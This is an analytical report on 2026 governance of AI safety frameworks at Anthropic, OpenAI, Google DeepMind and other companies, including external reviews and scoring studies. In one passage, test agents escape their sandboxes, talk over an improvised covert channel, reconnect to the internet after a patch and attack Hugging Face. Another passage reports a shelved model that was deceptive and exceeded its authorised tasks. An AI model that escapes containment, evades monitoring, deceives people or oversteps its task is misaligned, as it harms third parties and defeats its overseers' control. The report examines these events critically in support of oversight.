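If the board approves a weaker RSP despite the trust's objections, the trust can't stop the change from taking effect, but it can replace its directors with people who want the old wording back. Under the amendment rule, though, a proposal to restore that wording has to come from the chief executive and the RSO, so the new directors would first have to persuade, instruct or replace the chief executive. The trust could probably get the wording restored if it was determined enough, but it seems very unlikely to try over a single clause.

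The trust also has to fill its seats. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), described a seven-seat board on which the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tie, so if the board had split three to three over an amendment to the RSP, he would have both proposed the amendment and decided the vote. loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate of incorporation again before the listing, so these details may have changed.

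Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would gain real control only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be able to pick competent directors and still be unable to tell whether a particular model is dangerous. As loops notes, the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read the exact terms of the trust's powers.

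One reply is that the trust can rely on others to judge models. It can choose directors who are able to do so, and since April it can bring in outside reviewers to examine the evidence. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside stockholders' profits. The directors the trust chooses could therefore vote for a costly safety measure without having to show that it would make money. The trust can also comment publicly, since Anthropic (2026) gives it the closing commentary in the company's annual Public Benefit Report.

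The reply is strongest for a slow deterioration, which the trust could correct by changing directors over several years. It is much less convincing for a disputed amendment to the RSP, where the trust only has a right to be consulted and the founders are among those proposing the change. The power to request outside review would be the easiest for the trust to use, and the critics would have a good argument if it never did.

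### What METR found when it checked

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of the August Risk Report's section on misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that its developers would object to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but largely for a different reason. They attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring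 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

To its credit, Anthropic let the reviewers publish their review without redactions. METR reports that the company's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. However, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, which would have been inconsistent with the RSP's terms for a compulsory one. The reviewers also worked only from the company's internal report, so they could criticise its reasoning but had little way to check its facts. They expected different terms in future, after Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

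METR got much more access for its next review, which covered the automation of AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

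The date is a little awkward for Anthropic because, one week earlier, version 3.4 had revised the RSP's threshold for automated research for the second time since April. The company explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that AI tools could greatly speed up research without crossing it if overall progress was steady or slowing. The reason is coherent, and the timing alone is poor evidence that the company changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Mowshowitz does expect companies to change a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger grounds to change a rule while a decision under it is pending.

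Outside criticism seems to have had some effect on an earlier report. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Even allowing for those changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic can revise a report in response to such a finding, but the RSP does not require it to withdraw a model because a reviewer found the report's argument weak.

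### Decisions that need no amendment

The RSP's amendment rule covers neither Claude's constitution nor the Usage Policy, even though the documents are connected. For example, as part of its plans for models that can automate research, Anthropic intends to use AI to look for training that departs from the constitution. If Anthropic rewrote the constitution, it would change what this monitoring looks for without amending the RSP.

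Anthropic can also make its largest decisions without amending the RSP. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause probably changed Anthropic's safety stance more than most of the year's amendments did, yet version 3.4 remained in force. Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought fit. The RSP leaves release decisions to the chief executive and the RSO, so they could end the pause without asking the board for an amendment. They would need further approval only if marginal risk analysis played a major role in their case for resuming.

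## OpenAI's written rules and how they were applied in 2026

Anthropic's board has to approve any change to its safety framework. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides whether to change the framework and whether to release a model, and the directors can step in if they disagree. OpenAI had to use these rules under pressure in 2026, when its models broke into another company's systems and it twice paused some of its most advanced training. It published a good deal about its response, but much less about who made the decisions.

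### From test results to a release

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to sell it.

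A decision about a release goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could still cause severe harm and how well the protections work.
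4. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information about it. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) approves the accounts of how a model could cause harm and decides whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. But the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms, so a member who kept recommending delays could lose their seat within a year.

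Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". It is reasonable to prevent the SAG from holding up an urgent decision by never finishing its review, but the framework already has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, and leadership's power to bypass the SAG isn't limited to emergencies.

Staff have some chance of noticing when leadership overrides the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. The company promises to publish its own reasons for a major release, but not the SAG's recommendation.

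OpenAI's rules differ most from Anthropic's when a rival has already released a dangerous model. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards if it concludes that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The chief executive makes this decision under the usual procedure, whereas Anthropic's board and trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

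### Who can change the two frameworks

OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, has its own procedure for changes.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| May propose a change | Not specified | SAG; heads of safety systems and preparedness; chief information security officer; chief compliance officer; general counsel; executive leadership |
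| Reviews it | SAG | Legal department, with other relevant staff |
| Approves it | Chief executive or a delegate | Not specified |
| Directors' role | SSC can review; board can reverse | SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland see material updates "for oversight" |
| Publication | No deadline | Material changes and reasons within 30 days of the update |
| Regular check | At least once a year | At least once a year |

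Oddly, OpenAI doesn't name an approver in the part of the Frontier Governance Framework called "Update and approval process". The legal department runs that process, but it isn't clear whether it makes the final decision. For details of how it governs releases, OpenAI refers readers to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework, so the chief executive most likely approves changes to both documents. If that is the case, OpenAI should state it.

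"For oversight" is as vague here as in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by sending the SSC either a draft or the finished text. The document doesn't specify who judges whether an update is material, and updates that aren't material need not go to the directors.

The Irish subsidiary is involved because it is legally the provider of OpenAI's most capable general-purpose models in the EU. Its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. Another subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with the California law. The legal department also influences when the yearly assessment leads to changes, since it considers new laws, new model abilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

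The coalition Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. It points out that the newer framework lacks the commitment to stop developing a model at the Critical level, and that OpenAI only "may" seek outside input under it. The SAG also has a smaller role. These differences are serious because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. But the newer framework is broader in some ways, since it covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies, and counts much smaller disasters as severe. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

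### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices. It had little independence at first because some members were reviewing work they helped to run. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the committee's members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Matt Knight, the head of security.

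OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee in September 2024. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), management would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

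The same announcement promised a new, integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not give the committee this power. OpenAI may have meant a different document, but if it meant this one, the promised power was left out of the written rules.

Even the committee's power to delay a release is hard to find in OpenAI's written rules. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) repeated that the committee had this power. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework gave the committee "visibility into processes" and a right to review decisions, but mentioned only the board's power to reverse them.

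The company's restructuring in October 2025 gave the committee a firmer basis. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's account of the two agreements includes these conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
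- When the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits humanity. They may not consider stockholders' profits.
- The SSC belongs to the Foundation. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
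- Within a year, at least one other director must also sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

An approval right is much stronger than the power to review set out in the Preparedness Framework. If it covers releases, the chief executive's "final" decision also needs the committee's agreement. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also hasn't explained what counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has a say over, for example, adult content in ChatGPT.

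The rule about profits also has a gap. It binds directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, but the person he designates to make a decision under the Preparedness Framework may not be a director.

The best public evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Besides the two formal requests for delay, he described many occasions when the committee asked for more information before its "final review", which delayed a model. He also said the company had not pushed back. This suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, which is more than the Preparedness Framework requires. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or why, and he testified before the hardest decisions of the year.

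The committee's independence is less secure. In September 2026 all four of its 2024 members were still on the Foundation's ten-person board, and Kolter still chaired the committee. It is unclear whether the committee's membership had changed since 2024. Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so any other committee member would be overseeing a company they helped direct. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is also a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. The banks they run, Nubank and BNY, are also OpenAI customers. By September the company had not named the second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, though it had until late October to do so.

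The committee's members work part-time. They can demand reports from management and talk to the safety teams, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

### The Hugging Face breach

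The first big test of these rules came during the summer. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models inside closed computer environments, with some safeguards turned down to measure the models' full abilities. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target it.

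Not For Private Gain's chronology shows that OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed this the same month but did not realise what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents then found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

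No decision-maker has been named for the two most important decisions, to let the test continue in June and to resume it in July. These decisions may not have reached the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Preparedness Framework mainly covers releases and important systems for staff use, and the decision to keep a cybersecurity test running does not clearly fall under either. There may have been no rule about whom to consult, in which case the staff involved did not break one.

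OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but it was not running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning on these tests. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The SSC's role is known only from the start of the investigation, which OpenAI said the committee would oversee. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it took part in any decision before the attack. If the committee first heard of the problem in July, its power to halt a release could not have helped, because nobody was proposing a release.

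### A dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI was also changing who ran its safety work. Its head of safety systems announced in July that they were leaving, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The Financial Times then reported that at the end of the month OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026). The spokesperson said the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web first published Constantin's article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, without asking OpenAI for comment. When The Next Web updated the article on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its own report.

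The two accounts agree that senior staff take responsibility for separate subjects, but disagree about whether the result is still a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI could answer that Jain does. That may be enough for deciding whether one model is safe, but specialists in separate groups are less likely to notice a danger that involves several of their subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to evade monitoring.

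The reorganisation also affects the written rules, because the Frontier Governance Framework lets the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems each propose amendments. The head of safety systems had just left that job, and OpenAI's reply about the preparedness team did not mention a head. It is not known whether OpenAI consulted the SSC about the reorganisation, although the committee's task of overseeing safety processes would seem to include it.

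### The August pause and the "Critical" rating

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to internal tests and "expert assessments". Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made this judgement. It may well have done so, but the announcement mentions neither that group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee.

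OpenAI's rules for Critical models were incomplete. It had promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update was made. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and let some other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as something the framework required.

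Whether this was enough depends on how literally one reads "halt". On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all development until it had set a standard. OpenAI could reply that it had only failed to rule out the rating, and that its new requirements were the standard. That reply is plausible, but it means the company chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient while it was already developing the model. Not For Private Gain similarly complains that OpenAI was improvising protections it should have worked out beforehand.

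On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, though its own account named the breach as one of the two events behind the changes.

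According to eWeek, Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the changes to reporters, and Glaese said that OpenAI's requirements varied with the level of risk. Their explaining the decision publicly doesn't establish that either of them made it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names no decision-maker and does not mention the SAG or the SSC.

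That document does give some staff a new power to stop a training or test run themselves, whereas the SAG can only recommend that leadership hold back a model. An automated monitor now watches the most capable models while they train or take tests with tools. If it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The power is narrow because it applies to one activity at a time, but it would have been useful on 27 June.

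OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed Astra's Critical rating and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI supported this with its own tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the breach, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, compared with none for Astra.

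These are large improvements, but roughly one trick in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI had other layers of protection, including filters and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. Under the company's rules, Altman or his delegate decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, after a recommendation from the SAG. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement who made the decision, what the SAG recommended, or whether the SSC reviewed the decision.

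### September: a second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its most advanced training now runs without any live internet connection. A central system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

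This happened soon after OpenAI strengthened its controls in August, so those changes were not sufficient. But the company responded faster than it had in the summer, when it let a suspicious test continue for weeks. This time it stopped a whole class of work over what it described as limited access. It is unclear who ordered the pause, who agreed to end it, or whether the SSC played any part.

During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

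This is the clearest case from 2026 of a safety finding stopping a release at OpenAI, and the only one of these decisions linked to a named senior safety official. It is evidence that the company does not always ignore its safety staff, but weaker evidence about their formal power. Jain may have made the decision as Altman's delegate, persuaded him to make it, or only explained a decision Altman had already made. The SSC could also have asked for the delay. Kolter testified four months earlier, so this case can't be one of his two examples.

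The release was probably easier to stop because an agent that deceives customers and exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell. A model that worked well for customers but gave slightly too much help to hackers would be a harder test of who prevails.

### Safety cases, outside assessors and the promised rewrite

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because new abilities are hard to predict.

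Requiring staff to make a written argument for continuing a run could correct the weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed, because someone would have to decide to continue and defend that decision. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. How this affects who decides will depend on whether a reviewer can refuse. Under the Preparedness Framework, no staff reviewer can bind the chief executive.

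OpenAI also used its own models to attack its closed training environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. The company resumed its most advanced training with stronger defences. A safety case written before these attacks might have relied on barriers the models could break, so it matters that someone tests the argument as well as reading it.

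Outsiders are starting to do some of that testing. In November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began a pilot in which their researchers assess models and safeguards from inside OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on settling disputes and publishing results. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Assessors with good access could show the SSC problems that management had missed or played down, which would help its part-time members more than another formal power would.

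OpenAI may have other advisers whose role its published rules leave out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC, the SAG and a "Mission Advisory Council", and described all three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety. Neither framework mentions the council.

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and in September that it was working on a framework for its new safety documentation. It appears not to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version still seems to govern who decides, even though OpenAI has called the original framework obsolete for some models. The April 2025 version predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's right to approve safety actions or its place in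 the Foundation. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and it may have done so without publishing a new version.

The August announcement was about combining monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and did not propose changing the chief executive's role. If OpenAI follows its existing procedure, the SAG will review the new draft and Altman or his delegate will decide whether to adopt it. A version that gave the SAG a veto, or wrote the SSC's right of approval into the release procedure, would reduce Altman's power, so it would need his consent unless the board insisted on it.

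## Rules at other companies and studies that score them

Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people who accept the risk of releasing a model, but Google DeepMind does not. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "the appropriate governance function" decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework, so someone who objects to a change can't tell whom to contact.

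### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-makers

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. It was still the latest version on 23 September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that could automate AI research or evade human control. When a model reaches a threshold, staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For the more serious thresholds, they also write a safety case. The company can release the model only after the governance function accepts the remaining risk. High-risk uses inside the company need the same approval when the threshold concerns automating AI research or evading human control. The governance function can also let a small group of trusted testers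 use a model before staff have fully assessed its dangerous abilities.

When Google DeepMind judges the risk of misuse, it may consider that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI attach extra conditions to this kind of argument, but Google DeepMind treats it as one ordinary factor among several and doesn't require anyone else's approval.

The rule for changing the framework is just as vague. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The corporate bodies then "review" the new version, which could mean that they must approve it or only that they receive a copy.

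Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework but dropped them from version 3.0. In version 3.1, it added a one-paragraph governance section, where it writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but does not give the definitions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but calls this section thin.

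The councils may still exist, and Google (2026) describes expert reviews of its AI launches. Large companies also have a practical reason to leave names out, since they reorganise often. For example, OpenAI named its head of preparedness in a framework, and soon afterwards it was unclear whether anyone held the job.

But a reorganisation can also change who has a say. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Google DeepMind's published rules don't make clear whether this team is part of the "appropriate governance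 function" or only gives advice. The move matters more if the team is part of that function, because Google would then have changed who judges its models without editing the framework.

### Named executives at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's current rules are more specific. They are in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index grades AI companies twice a year.

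Research and product teams at Meta review the assessment of a model's remaining risk, with specialists from other fields if needed. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more tests, require stronger safeguards or approve the release. Under Meta's framework, release also requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, after consultation with the relevant teams, so the director probably can't approve a model alone.

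The director is responsible for updating the framework and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases under it. Meta requires the Chief AI Officer to give the director enough staff, money and computing power. This offers some protection against neglect but doesn't prevent the director from being overruled. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the framework doesn't specify whether the board can stop a release.

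Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over these risks. It was the only company to score well for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve companies by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but Stelling and colleagues found the officer's duties unclear. Employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously and are protected from retaliation.

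Under the clearest rule in the Amazon framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, if a model exceeds one of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, the testers must report it to the senior vice president for the team developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. This prevents the development team from keeping the result to itself. But being told about a result doesn't in itself give anyone the power to stop a release, and the senior vice president is responsible for the team that built the model.

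### Naver's board and xAI's gap

Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives its directors more power than any of these companies does. Its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI's board can only step in after management has decided.

Naver's directors may lack the information they need to use their power well. Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and 0% for internal audit. Naver does test its models every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold, which is a firmer schedule than most companies have. Its models are not among the most capable, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies in this position may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

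Elon Musk's company xAI is at the other extreme. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's August 2025 framework does not specify who decides on a release, and it identifies no board committee, advisory group or auditor. xAI does assign "risk owners" to reduce particular risks. It also allows a model's release despite a worrying test result if the expected benefits outweigh the risks, but does not identify who would make that judgment.

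xAI is one of the few companies to mention consulting its whole staff on anything. It says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. A survey could alert management to a danger it had missed, but it gives employees no say over a particular release or a change to the rules.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Within each area, some criteria count for more than others.

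Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% if the company doesn't mention the practice, 50% if it describes it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if the description could hardly be better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three areas. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

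The median company scored 20% on governance. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, Amazon 21%, Naver 18%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Only Magic and Cohere scored lower.

An imaginary company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 75%. The gap of 55 percentage points was the largest in the four areas. Banks and power stations have had risk committees and auditors for decades, so the researchers think AI companies may not have adopted existing methods. By contrast, the imaginary company would score only 39% for analysing risks, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do much better.

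These are the scores most relevant to who can question or stop a decision:

| Practice | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee overseeing risk | Naver and OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic 25%; the other nine 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; the other ten 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; the other eight 0% |
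| Advisory committee | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver 25%; Anthropic 10% |
| Staff who challenge management | G42, NVIDIA and OpenAI, 50% | Anthropic and Meta 25%; the other seven 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; the other seven 0% |

Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for that, including Google DeepMind, even though it doesn't name the decision-maker. Companies have written much less about who may disagree with the decision.

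G42's high score needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A company helped by people who think in terms of this checklist will probably include more of what is on it. G42 does have good practices on paper, including a governance board of four senior staff, among them its general counsel and head of technology risk, and a promise of outside audits every year.

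### How one clause became 50%

The scores for internal audit depend heavily on judgement. Microsoft places its framework under its "broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". The researchers gave Microsoft 50% because it commits to an independent audit but doesn't make clear what the auditors would examine. They might test whether the safeguards work, or only check that staff completed the required steps.

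G42 promised independent internal audits "to verify compliance with our policy." The researchers gave it 25% for this because checking compliance is different from checking whether the safeguards are effective.

Microsoft received twice G42's score for a promise that might turn out to be no broader. The higher score can be defended because Microsoft's wording at least leaves room for the more useful kind of audit, but another grader could reasonably have preferred G42 for being clear about what it would do. Stelling and colleagues accept that graders may disagree in such cases. They publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can change a score they think is wrong.

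The board scores are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know who can block a change. Naver and OpenAI both got 90%, although Naver's directors make the decision and OpenAI's can only reverse a decision. Anthropic's board must approve every amendment to its safety policy, which gives it more control than OpenAI's board, but Anthropic got only 25% because its board has no dedicated risk committee.

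### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index scored nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using test results, news reports and research papers as well as their safety frameworks. In April, the institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey so they could describe practices they hadn't published. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied.

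Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F. Each graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't trace a grade back to a clause as they can with SaferAI's scores, though they can see some of the experts' comments.

| Company | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
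|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The last four companies had not published a safety framework, so outsiders have no framework to check for who approves a change. The Future of Life Institute notes that the three Chinese companies may lack one partly because China relies more on binding rules and official standards than on voluntary promises. Mistral, which is French, had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish a framework.

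Three of the four indicators in the "governance and accountability" grade are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about the company's legal structure and mission. The grade therefore has less to do with decisions about models than a reader might expect from its name. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both scored close to zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

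The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index said that independent oversight of decisions made under safety frameworks is weak across the industry. They also criticised Google DeepMind for lacking clear decision-making authority, and the index recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit. According to the institute, it is still unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

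The index recommends that OpenAI "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". Taken literally, this would give an advisory group of staff a veto over releases.

Giving the group a veto would transfer real power to it, but Sam Altman could weaken the veto because he controls who sits on the group. The veto would be much stronger if the board's Safety and Security Committee appointed the members. A milder reform would leave the final decision with Altman but require him to send each override, with his reasons, to the committee before the release.

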